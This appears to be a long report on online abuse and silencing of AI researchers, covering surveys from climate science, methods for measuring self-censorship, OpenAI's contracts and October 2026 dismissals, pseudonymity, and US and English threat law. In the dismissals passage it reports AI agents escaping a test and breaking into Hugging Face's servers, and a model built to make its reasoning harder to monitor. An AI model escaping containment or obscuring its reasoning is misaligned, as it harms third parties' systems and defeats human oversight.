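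Abuse does not silence everyone. Among the abused climate scientists, 41% said the abuse had made them less likely to post about climate change, and 23% said it had made them more likely to. In Nature's survey, 85% said their dealings with the media were always or mostly positive, although those attacked most often were the most likely to say that their willingness to speak had changed greatly. Media centres' contact lists probably leave out scientists who have stopped giving interviews, so surveys that use those lists will tend to miss people silenced by abuse.

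*Mental Health and Coping Strategies of Health Communicators Who Faced Online Abuse* (Wight, Tenove and colleagues, 2025) found more withdrawal among Canadians who had discussed the pandemic online. Of the 34 who completed a questionnaire, 18 had reduced or suspended their online presence and 14 had seriously considered giving up health communication. The sample was small, and the researchers sought out women and members of ethnic minorities, so these proportions can't be generalized to all health experts. Participants who took practical steps, such as blocking hostile accounts or asking for help, seemed more likely to stay online.

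Employers gave little help to the harassed COVID-19 researchers in Science's survey: 8% received technological help, 7% legal help, 6% mental health support and 5% security, though some of the others may not have needed any. Among intimidated scientists who consulted their human resources department, 27% found it supportive, 39% called it useless and 19% said it had made things worse. By comparison, 91% found friends outside work supportive.

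More recent interviews suggest that institutions have been slow to improve. Mede and Volk (2026), in *Public backlash against science communicators*, interviewed 15 university communications staff in nine countries in 2023 and found that few of their institutions had formal procedures or dedicated staff for such attacks. Schmitt and Reich's *Beyond expectation*, based on interviews with 13 climate researchers, found that help can fade as harassment escalates, when the target most needs it. Germany has had a national advice service for researchers, Scicomm-Support, since July 2023, according to HIIG's *From Hate Speech to Death Threats* (2024).

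### How far the comparison with AI holds

Public exposure very probably increases harassment in the AI field too. Jacob Coxon and Helen Toner became targets of hostility after events made them famous, while thousands of their colleagues went on working unnoticed. If AI follows the pattern in climate science, a researcher who publishes technical papers and avoids reporters faces a fairly low risk, and the famous cases are a poor guide to what that researcher can expect.

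Politics also contributes to harassment in both fields. Science found that harassment was especially strongly linked to certain public positions, such as saying that ivermectin should not be used against COVID-19 without good evidence that it worked. Blümel told HIIG that anger over political decisions can turn into attacks on the researchers whose findings support those decisions. Holt, the imaginary writer of the essay on licences, would be in a similar position if a legislator put her proposal into a bill.

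AI researchers can offend more sides than climate, food or plant scientists tend to. Peetz and colleagues chose climate scientists because their attackers tend to come from the political right, and food and plant scientists because theirs tend to come from left-wing and green groups. A safety researcher at Anthropic may hear from accelerationists, campaigners for a pause, ethics researchers and angry customers.

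Attacks by peers set AI apart less than they first appear to. Pedro Domingos was a professor in Gebru's own field, but the German respondents also described hostility from colleagues, often at work or at conferences. AI may be unusual in that so much of the quarrelling between colleagues happens in public, where their followers can join in.

Employment is a larger difference. A university rarely has a financial stake in what its climate scientists find, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have a large one in what people believe about AI. Staff at these companies can get better protection than most academics, as Anthropic's reports to the police show. An employee who criticises the company may be less sure of getting that protection, and may face pressure from the employer as well as from strangers.

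Abuse is harder to count in debates about AI risk because the field has no settled consensus. Of the climate scientists who reported abuse, 91% said that people had attacked their work and 81% said that people had attacked their credibility. If a stranger tells a climatologist that warming is a hoax, researchers can safely assume that the message isn't scientific criticism. But someone who tells Holt that her estimate of extinction risk is worthless may be a competent researcher with a good argument. Counting every attack on credibility would therefore exaggerate harassment more in AI than in climate science. Mede and Volk point to a useful distinction between a message's argument and its tone, since someone can make a legitimate point abusively.

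### What a survey of AI researchers would have to ask

It is unclear whether anyone has done a comparable survey of AI researchers. The surveys described here do not give separate results for them, though the German sample covered every discipline and probably included some.

Such a survey should ask about specific acts, as Peetz and colleagues did, because people disagree about what "harassment" means. "Has anyone threatened to injure or kill you in the past twelve months?" is a better question than "Have you been harassed?" It should also ask how often each act occurred, since one insult is a different experience from two hundred, and whether the sender was a stranger, a customer, a colleague or a manager. Respondents often won't know who the sender was, so the survey should include "don't know" as an answer. Questions about media appearances, public positions on regulation and help from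 employers would allow comparison with the older surveys. To find out whether abuse had made people say less, the survey would also need to ask what they had withheld and why.

Finding the right people to survey would be harder than writing the questions. A list of conference authors, like the list of published authors Science used, would leave out campaigners, policy staff and engineers who don't publish. Company employees might not trust a questionnaire sent to their work address. Lauri, Mauranen and colleagues surveyed their own research community for *Exploring Experiences of Silencing and Exterior Pressure among Climate and Atmospheric Scientists* (2026), then discussed the problem in small groups. An AI company could do the same, but only an outside body could credibly ask its staff whether the company itself had put pressure on them.

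The organisers should also plan for silence from most of the people they invite. They could pick 200 non-respondents at random and pay them to answer a single question about whether they had faced an attack. Suppose Science had done this, nearly all 200 had answered, and 20% had said yes. The estimate for everyone invited would then be

(5.3% × 38%) + (94.7% × 20%) = 21%

A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points, which is far narrower than a range from 2% to 97%.

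## Who stops speaking, and how to tell that harassment is the cause

A good survey could estimate how many AI researchers have received threats. It is harder to estimate how many essays, interviews and warnings those threats have prevented, partly because many other pressures also keep people quiet. For staff at AI companies, fear of their employer is probably a stronger pressure than fear of strangers.

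### How abuse leads to silence

The simplest way harassment silences people is by deterring them. Holt, the imaginary researcher who wrote the essay on licences, gets a message naming the hall where she is due to speak, and she cancels the talk. Her colleague has received no abuse, but deletes a similar draft after watching two thousand strangers call Holt a fraud. Watching abuse may silence more people than receiving it, because each target has so many onlookers. If 500 of Holt's peers see the pile-on and one in fifty decides to keep quiet, the harassment has silenced ten people besides Holt.

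Abuse also uses up time and money, so it can silence someone who isn't frightened. *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, an anonymous guide for whistleblowers on the EA Forum, describes how this can happen. The writer says that the leader of a major AI laboratory threatened them. They moved around, hired a lawyer and ran down their savings, and they put the price of a bodyguard in the low four figures a day. They also declined to speak in a country where some of the laboratory's shareholders had influence. Nobody has corroborated the threat, and the guide repeats unsupported suspicions about a former OpenAI researcher's death, so its claims call for caution. But anyone who believed they faced such a threat would have little time left to write about AI.

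A well-meaning employer may add to the silence. Holt's press office might suggest that she turn down interviews until things calm down, and then never tell her that they have. Or Holt might go on arguing, but only in a private chat or under a pseudonym, so that her friends would still hear her reasons but a legislator drafting a bill would not.

### Measuring what people did not say

Someone who has stopped posting may be frightened, busy, bored or bound by a new contract, and may not know which of these mattered most. People can also give misleading answers when asked why they stopped. A campaigner might say threats made her cancel a talk she would have cancelled anyway, and an executive might not want to admit that a stranger had scared him.

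One solution is to compare how much people post before and after an attack. Suppose Holt posts about AI risk 20 times in the month before the pile-on and 8 times in the month after, a fall of 12. Over the same two months, similar researchers whom nobody attacked go from 20 posts to 15, perhaps because a big news story has ended. The estimated effect of the attack is the difference between the two falls:

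(20 − 8) − (20 − 15) = 7 posts

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the comparison group. People often attract abuse when they are unusually active, so their posting would probably have fallen anyway. The comparison researchers therefore need to have had a similar burst of activity. If they saw the attack on Holt and posted less out of fear, the true effect is larger than seven posts. What Holt posts about also matters, because she could post as often as before and never mention AI again.

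A list experiment is useful when people are reluctant to admit that they kept quiet. Researchers randomly split a sample into two groups and ask each person how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. One group's list has four harmless statements, such as "I went to a conference this year". The other group's list has the same four plus "I kept quiet about an AI risk because strangers might abuse me". If the averages are 1.6 and 1.8, about 20% of people have kept quiet for that reason.

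A third group could see "because my employer might punish me" instead, to compare abuse with the main rival explanation. If that group averaged 1.9, the figure for fear of the employer would be 30%. However, list experiments need very large samples. With 500 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about one statement, each estimate has a margin of error of around 12 percentage points, so 20% and 30% would be indistinguishable. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 3,000 people per group, or 9,000 in total, which would require the staff of several AI companies.

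### What studies of withdrawal have found

General surveys suggest that some onlookers withdraw. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 4,248 American adults in January 2017, 27% said they had decided not to post something after seeing other people harassed online, and 13% said they had stopped using a service. These answers don't show whether people held back a single post or stopped discussing a subject altogether.

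Young women seem to be the most likely to withdraw. In a 2016 survey by Data & Society, an American research institute, 41% of female internet users aged 15 to 29 said they censored themselves to avoid harassment, compared with 33% of men the same age and 24% of everyone aged 30 and over. Part of the age gap may exist only because young people post more and so have more to hold back.

Both surveys rely on people's own explanations. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) instead measured behaviour, using 57 million comments on Wikipedia editors' personal discussion pages. They compared editors who had received a toxic comment with similarly active editors who had received an ordinary one. Toxic comments were associated with half a day to two days less activity per editor in the short term, and with a higher risk of leaving the project. Some editors may already have been losing an argument and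 thinking of leaving when they were insulted, so the insult may not explain the whole loss.

The study of toxic replies on Twitter described earlier found the opposite: people who received them were more likely than others to keep talking. This may be because Wikipedia's editors volunteer to write an encyclopaedia, while many people on Twitter are there to argue. The surveys of climate scientists found both reactions, with some speaking less after abuse and others speaking more. If the same is true in the AI debate, abuse probably changes who takes part as well as how many, by driving out people who dislike fighting.

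### Signs of silence in the AI debate

In the AI debate, the evidence that abuse has silenced people is weak. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that threats and violent language had executives reconsidering "how they talk about their products". This suggests that they were choosing their words more carefully, but the Journal did not report that any of them had stopped discussing the dangers. The most prominent executives continued to do so. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both warned publicly of "serious" risks, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), five months after a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. But chief executives have bodyguards and are paid partly to speak, so their behavior is weak evidence of how abuse affects everyone else.

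Some researchers hide their names. On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints in full. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. But they blamed employers, saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Platformer fairly complained that they offered few details, but people who say a contract is silencing them can't reasonably be expected to describe what it covers.

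Thirteen people who chose to sign a letter can't represent thousands of employees, and there appears to be no public, representative survey of AI company staff on this question.

### Contracts and publication rules

Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff who refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement risked losing their equity. After the terms became public in May that year, OpenAI dropped them and began releasing former staff from their promises. The "Right to Warn" letter followed within weeks.

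The timing helps to separate the two causes. Critics of OpenAI had no reason to expect less abuse from strangers in June than in April, but they had less to fear from the contract. So if more of them spoke in June, the contract is a more likely reason for their earlier silence than abuse. This isn't proof, because several prominent safety researchers had just left OpenAI and the subject was in the news anyway, which could also have encouraged critics to speak.

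OpenAI replied to the letter that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", and pointed out that staff could use an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Employees can use a hotline to warn managers, but it doesn't help those who think the managers are the problem. That summer, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*. Five senators also wrote to Altman, noting that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from reprisal and asking whether it followed the same rule itself (*Letter to OpenAI*, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office).

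A company can also restrict what its researchers publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready the world was for advanced AI, gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving in 2024, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing economic research with unwelcome findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. At least two employees quit over this, according to the report. An outsider who saw only that OpenAI's economists had gone quiet might have wrongly blamed harassment.

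### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its records, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

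The inquiry that led to the dismissals reportedly began with a leak. In September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to make its reasoning harder for humans to follow. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, says OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that the company found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks, because weeks earlier one of its engineers had been arrested on suspicion of bugging a room where executives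 met.

The three describe what happened differently. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the article and argue that it damaged their own work, which aimed to get companies to agree not to build models that humans can't monitor. They also deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Each of them gives a separate account of the dismissal:

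| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and senior staff knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details |
| Wang | She had opened an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

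Korbak says OpenAI gave him the reason for his firing only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), he describes a guard taking his badge and walking him out of the building.

OpenAI denies that it punished the three researchers for their views. It said that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations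 and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. Someone leaking secrets would use disappearing messages, but they are also a common precaution among people who worry about security. OpenAI has not said what the three disclosed. Employers often have legal reasons to keep quiet about dismissals, but without details the accusation can't be checked. On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. Constantin reports that they requested answers by November 13.

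OpenAI has fired other people in similarly disputed circumstances. In April 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* mentions a safety executive who lost her job after opposing the release of AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". None of these cases proves that OpenAI fires people for dissent, but employees may become more careful even without proof.

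That is why the dismissals could silence people even if OpenAI is entirely right about the three researchers. Korbak and colleagues write that statements about their firing have left former coworkers "afraid to speak". They worked closely with these people and may well have heard this from them, but they also have an interest in showing that OpenAI treated them badly, and they name no one who has gone quiet. The fear is plausible mainly because the rule is unclear. If OpenAI had said that Korbak sent METR a particular file, his coworkers could avoid sending such files. They know only that OpenAI objected to the way he communicated, so the safest course is to say less to outsiders about everything.

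Researchers could test this by counting OpenAI staff's public statements about safety in the three months before and after October 1, and comparing the change with that at Anthropic. Strangers were presumably abusing the staff of both companies at about the same rate, so a much larger fall at OpenAI would point to the employer rather than harassment. The comparison would miss private conversations with groups such as METR, which the three researchers were most worried about.

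Activists, like employees, may keep quiet for reasons other than harassment. For example, they may be cautious because Anthropic's security staff keep track of "persons of interest", a practice Boguslaw describes. But fear of losing a job over AI is less common outside the companies, so abuse may account for a larger share of the silence there.

### People who spoke anyway

Many people discussed the dangers of AI in public in 2026, so neither threats nor employers have shut down the debate. Jacob Coxon's resignation reached a very large audience. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reported that more than 100 people signed an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, signed a letter calling for a slower pace.

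The July letter is good evidence that many employees were willing to criticise their industry as a group. It doesn't show that any of them would have done so alone, because a company can't easily fire 394 people and a stranger has little reason to single out one signatory among a thousand. It also came before the October dismissals, so it can't show how staff felt afterwards.

Harassment can silence many people even when many others are still speaking. If 1,000 people speak out and abuse stops another 300 from doing so, the debate has lost almost a quarter of its possible participants, even though it looks lively. The loss would matter more if the 300 knew things the others didn't, or if most of them were young women.

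An attack can give its target a larger audience. The lawyer Nathan Calvin responded to OpenAI's subpoena by publicly accusing the company of intimidation, and *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) covered the dispute in Fortune. Very few three-person groups get such coverage. "Beff Jezos" gained followers after Forbes revealed his name, and far more people have now heard of Balesni, Korbak and Wang than had in September.

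But the attention goes to people with an unusual story and a well-known opponent. The cases where an attack backfired are also the ones the public knows about, because the target kept speaking.

### What pseudonyms give and what they cost

A pseudonym can prevent some of this silence because it hides a writer from both employers and strangers. An engineer who thinks her company's tests are inadequate may also be more candid under a pseudonym, about her colleagues' doubts as well as her own. All four signers of "A Right to Warn" who were then at OpenAI signed anonymously. Without that option, the letter might have come only from people who had already left or worked elsewhere.

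When an author is anonymous, readers can't judge who is speaking. *How to Stay Healthy and Well* accuses an unnamed leader of threatening an unnamed person. Nobody can ask the leader for a reply or check whether the author has a grievance that would explain the accusation. The author may have excellent reasons for staying anonymous, but the story is only weak evidence of how often AI companies threaten their critics.

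Pseudonyms also protect people who abuse others. The "Bili Franklin" account, supposedly run by a Google product manager, spread insults about Timnit Gebru that a real manager would probably have hesitated to post under their own name. Banning pseudonyms would be a poor remedy, because people such as Pedro Domingos and Michael Lissack attacked Gebru under their real names. A ban would also reveal the engineer's identity to her employer and to strangers who dislike her, while a determined abuser could still lie about his name.

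It is better if someone trustworthy knows who the writer is. A journalist can confirm that a source works at OpenAI without printing the source's name, and the forum Blind does something similar by requiring a company email address. Readers then know that the speaker is a real employee, but not whether the employee is telling the truth. Such a check would have exposed "Franklin" at once. Someone who knows the writer's name can also act if the writer threatens people.

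Even this gives limited protection. The guide warns that a journalist who keeps a name secret can't stop colleagues from working it out from context. If only five people attended the meeting an anonymous engineer describes, her managers can narrow their suspicions to those five.

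## When violent language is a crime

Laws against threats can also silence people, because those unsure where the legal limit lies may avoid saying anything near it. American judges have repeatedly cited this as a reason to let the state punish only a little violent language. The First Amendment bars any law "abridging the freedom of speech", but Calvert (2023) writes in *Counterman v. Colorado* that "'no law' doesn't really mean what it says". Courts have gradually excluded a few categories of speech from the amendment's protection.

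Two of those categories, true threats and incitement, matter here. True threats do harm mainly through the fear they cause. Incitement is speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, and the harm comes from what listeners then do.

### From Watts to Virginia v. Black

In 1966 an 18-year-old named Watts joined a discussion of police brutality at a rally in Washington. He said he would refuse the draft, and that if the army ever made him carry a gun, President Lyndon Johnson would be "the first man I want to get in my sights". An army investigator heard him, and a jury convicted him of threatening the president. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Watts v. United States* (1969), calling the remark "political hyperbole". Watts had made it in a political argument, it depended on an event he had sworn would never happen, and his audience had laughed. Justice Douglas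 also listed convictions that earlier courts had upheld, including that of a man who wished President Wilson in hell and said he would put him there if he could.

The modern test for incitement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader told a rally of hooded men, some with guns, that there might have to be "some revengeance taken" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish such advocacy only when it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. People may therefore legally argue that violence is morally necessary, though they may be breaking the law if they prepare a group to commit it.

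*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982) arose from a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. An appeals court later summarised the facts in *Planned Parenthood of the Columbia/Willamette, Inc. v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2002, on Justia), a ruling on abortion protesters. Activists watched the shops, read out the names of Black customers who broke the boycott and printed them in a newspaper. Charles Evers of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, told a crowd that if he caught anyone in those shops, "we're gonna break your damn neck". Somebody fired birdshot at two boycott-breakers' houses during the boycott. The merchants sued for lost business and won in the state courts, but the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for the NAACP, according to the Federalist Society. The justices found that Evers's speeches had not led to violence, and that nothing else suggested he had authorised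 any. They also held that the merchants could not recover damages for threats to shun people. The ruling would protect much online shaming, including lists of people who liked a post that others object to.

*Virginia v. Black* (2003) concerned three men whom Virginia had convicted over two cross burnings. Barry Black had led a Klan rally in a field with the owner's permission, and the other two had tried to burn a cross in a Black neighbour's yard. The justices held that Virginia could ban cross burning done to intimidate. But most of them held that the state could not treat the burning alone as sufficient evidence of intent to intimidate, so Black's conviction could not stand. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case, Justice O'Connor defined true threats as statements in which the speaker "means to communicate a serious expression of an intent" to commit unlawful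 violence against particular people. The speaker need not plan to carry out the threat, because it can frighten the target either way.

### What the speaker has to know

Anthony Elonis posted violent lyrics on Facebook about killing his estranged wife, attacking a kindergarten class and cutting the throat of an FBI agent who had visited him. He called the posts therapy and compared them to rap. The jury only had to decide whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that others would take the posts as threats. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this was not enough to convict him under the federal threats statute, because it would make carelessness a crime. The justices did not decide whether recklessness would be enough, or what the First Amendment required. An appeals court later upheld the conviction anyway, concluding that a properly instructed jury would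 also have found him guilty.

The Supreme Court answered the constitutional question in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, known in court as C.W., and opened another account each time she blocked him. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, some messages were banal, some suggested he was watching her, and others were hostile, such as "You're not being good for human relations. Die." C.W. stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado convicted him of stalking, and a judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison, as Howe reports in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*.

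The Colorado courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find Counterman's messages threatening. The justices voted 7–2 to vacate his conviction and held that prosecutors must also prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the messages as threatening violence. They did not hold that the messages were lawful.

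Suppose three people send Holt, the imaginary researcher, the words "You'll be dead by Friday". The first wants to terrify her. The second means it as a joke, realises she may well take it seriously, and sends it anyway. The third, a teenager, thinks he is quoting a film everyone knows, and it never occurs to him that she might be frightened. Under *Counterman*, the state can punish the first two if a reasonable person would find the message threatening, but it cannot punish the third.

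Justice Kagan's opinion explains this as a compromise. A purely objective test would deter people from lawful speech they feared a jury might misread. Requiring proof that the speaker wanted to threaten would protect too many dangerous people. Incitement requires stronger proof of intent because it is so close to ordinary political protest.

Justice Barrett, in dissent, would have kept the objective test. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought recklessness might be too low a standard outside stalking cases. She warned that jurors are more likely to interpret what people with fringe opinions say as a threat. Her warning could apply to a campaigner who believes that AI companies are about to kill everyone, if jurors find that belief bizarre.

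Courts have since applied the ruling, and threats can still be prosecuted. In *United States v. Hunt* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Brendan Hunt, who posted a video two days after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He urged people to return with guns and kill members of Congress, and said he would go himself if someone gave him a gun. The statute already required an intent to intimidate or retaliate against officials, which is more than recklessness. In *State v. Fair* (2024), New Jersey's highest court considered the case of a man who had shouted at police officers about a "head shot" and posted that he knew where they lived. The court accepted recklessness as the mental state, but held that prosecutors must also show that a reasonable person in the victim's position would have felt threatened, and it sent the case back for a new trial.

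### Threats without threatening words

The 2002 abortion ruling is the most relevant to lists of AI executives and researchers. Between March 1993 and July 1994, gunmen killed three American doctors, David Gunn, George Patterson and John Britton. Before each murder, activists circulated a "WANTED" or "unWANTED" poster naming the doctor. Paul Hill, who killed Britton, had helped prepare one of the posters.

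Many opponents of abortion condemned the killings. Some who disagreed with that condemnation broke away and founded the American Coalition of Life Activists. In January 1995 the coalition released a poster headed "GUILTY" that named thirteen doctors as the "Deadly Dozen", gave home addresses for some of them and offered $5,000 for information leading to their arrest, conviction and loss of their licences. The next day the FBI offered the doctors protection and advised them to wear bulletproof vests. A second poster named Robert Crist and asked people to write to him or picket his neighbourhood. The coalition also supplied material for a website, the "Nuremberg Files", which listed about 200 people it called abortionists. The site printed the names of working doctors in black, greyed out the names of the wounded and struck through the names of the dead.

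Four doctors and two clinics sued the American Coalition of Life Activists over material that contained no explicit threat. They sued under FACE, a federal law against using a "threat of force" to intimidate people who provide reproductive health care, and a jury awarded them $107 million. In *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists*, a panel of three appeals judges threw out the verdict in an opinion by Kozinski (2001). The panel reasoned that the coalition had at most exposed the doctors to violence by unconnected people and had not threatened to harm them itself.

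A larger panel of the same court then reversed that ruling 6–5 and upheld the finding of liability, but ordered the trial court to reconsider the punitive damages. Judge Rymer reasoned that by 1995 the poster format "had acquired currency as a death threat". Three murders had followed three earlier posters, and the coalition knew that the doctors were aware of this. One of its leaders testified, "if I was an abortionist, I would be afraid". Rymer compared the posters to a case in which an anti-abortion activist parked two Ryder trucks at a clinic after the Oklahoma City bomber had used a Ryder truck. She distinguished Evers's speeches because he had not singled anyone out, there was no history of anyone's neck being broken, and his listeners had kept shopping at the boycotted stores.

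Kozinski, now dissenting with four other judges, argued that the majority had failed to apply its own definition of a threat. His argument has some merit, because "someone may kill you" is a different statement from "we will kill you," and the court did not require proof that the coalition controlled the killers. But the coalition had deliberately copied the format of posters that preceded murders, and the doctors could reasonably have understood its posters to mean both. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

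The ruling binds federal courts only in the western states, but those include California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. It used an objective test for threats, which *Counterman* no longer allows on its own. The verdict would probably still have survived, because FACE requires an intent to intimidate and the trial judge found that the defendants had that intent.

### The statutes in America and Britain

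Even when the Constitution allows the state to punish a message, prosecutors need a statute that covers it. Federal prosecutors can charge a threat to injure someone under 18 U.S.C. § 875(c) if it crosses state lines, as most online threats do. The charge carries up to five years in prison. They can charge repeated messages under the stalking statute, § 2261A, if the sender intended, for example, to harass or intimidate the victim, and the conduct caused substantial emotional distress or a reasonable fear of serious injury.

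California's criminal threats law, Penal Code § 422, is harder to satisfy. The speaker must threaten death or great bodily injury and intend the words as a threat. The threat must be "so unequivocal, unconditional, immediate, and specific" that it conveys a serious purpose and an immediate prospect that the speaker will carry it out. It must also put the victim in sustained and reasonable fear. Since § 422 already required intent, *Counterman* changed little for prosecutors in California.

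In England and Wales, section 181 of the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to send a threat of death or serious harm, punishable by up to five years in prison. The sender must intend someone to fear that the threat will be carried out, or be reckless about whether someone will, which is close to the American standard. But "serious harm" includes serious financial loss, and a separate offence covers "grossly offensive" messages that would usually be legal in the United States. English courts have made allowances for jokes. In 2012 the High Court quashed the conviction of Paul Chambers, who had tweeted that he would blow up an airport if it didn't reopen in time for his flight.

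### Five statements

The table applies the American tests to five statements from, or modelled on, the debate over AI.

| Statement | True threat? | Incitement? |
|---|---|---|
| "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die." | No | No |
| States should be ready to bomb a data centre that defies a global ban. | No | No |
| "I hope that chief executive dies." | No, as a single public post | No |
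| Ten researchers' names beside praise for a killer | Probably not | Very unlikely |
| "I know where you park. Thursday is your last day", sent to Holt | Yes, if the sender was at least reckless | No |

Predicting that AI will kill everyone is not a threat, because the speaker isn't announcing a plan to kill anyone. Rymer gave the example of a doctor who tells a patient, "You have cancer and will die within six months". The patient may be terrified, but the doctor hasn't threatened him. Someone who makes the prediction also isn't asking anyone to break the law. Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued that talk of extinction radicalised the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home. Even if she is right, the prediction wouldn't be incitement, which requires the speaker to intend violence and expect it almost at once.

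In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this was far too little, and in the TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* he proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on such runs. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, other governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce the ban.

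Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* was a hostile reading of Yudkowsky's essay. Its headline had some basis, because he had ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Some other critics wrongly claimed that he had proposed a nuclear attack. Two days after the essay appeared, he explained that he meant a conventional strike, carried out even if the other country might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

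The airstrike passage clearly meets neither legal test. It threatens no particular person and describes what governments should do if they agree on a ban and a country defies it. Yudkowsky could not order such a strike himself, and nobody could have carried one out immediately.

After the firebombing, Yudkowsky defended the distinction between state force, which people can predict and avoid by obeying the law, and violence by individuals (*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, 2026). He also argued that attacking one executive or company would be useless because others would keep building AI. One commenter replied that states can be lawless too, and that nobody should hope that sane people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

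Yudkowsky's distinction matters a great deal morally, but he would be within the law without it. *Brandenburg* protects even the commenter's remark, because it is an abstract argument about when violence is justified. It might not protect someone who said "burn it now" to an angry crowd holding petrol bombs outside a data centre.

"I hope that chief executive dies" expresses hatred but no intention to kill. A century ago, a similar remark about the president could lead to a conviction, but since *Watts* that has been very unlikely. Repetition and direct contact can make such a wish criminal. Counterman's "Die" was also grammatically closer to a wish than a promise, but he sent it to a woman who kept blocking him and had reason to think he was following her. If somebody sent such a wish to an engineer from twenty accounts, with remarks about her car, prosecutors could consider a stalking charge.

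Suppose a website names ten AI researchers under the word "guilty", beside a drawing that celebrates a man who shot a chief executive. Praising a killer is legal, and so is publishing names to shame people, though an anti-doxxing statute might apply if the site added home addresses. The list would be incitement only if its author intended to provoke an imminent attack and one was likely, which is hard to show for a page that people may read months later.

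Whether a website listing AI researchers is a true threat depends on what has happened before. The "GUILTY" posters frightened doctors because three similar posters had preceded murders. No such series of killings has followed lists of AI researchers, so a court would probably protect the site. The site would become much riskier for its author if a named researcher were murdered and the author struck through the victim's name. The researchers also could not rely on FACE, as the doctors did, because it covers reproductive health care and places of worship but not AI laboratories.

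The message "I know where you park. Thursday is your last day" names a day and suggests that the sender has watched Holt. A reasonable person would take it as a threat of violence, and the sender would have difficulty claiming that this had never occurred to him. If he sent it from another state, § 875(c) could apply. California would also have to prove that he meant it as a threat and that Holt suffered sustained fear. The crime does not depend on whether he would have come on Thursday, which is a question for threat assessors.

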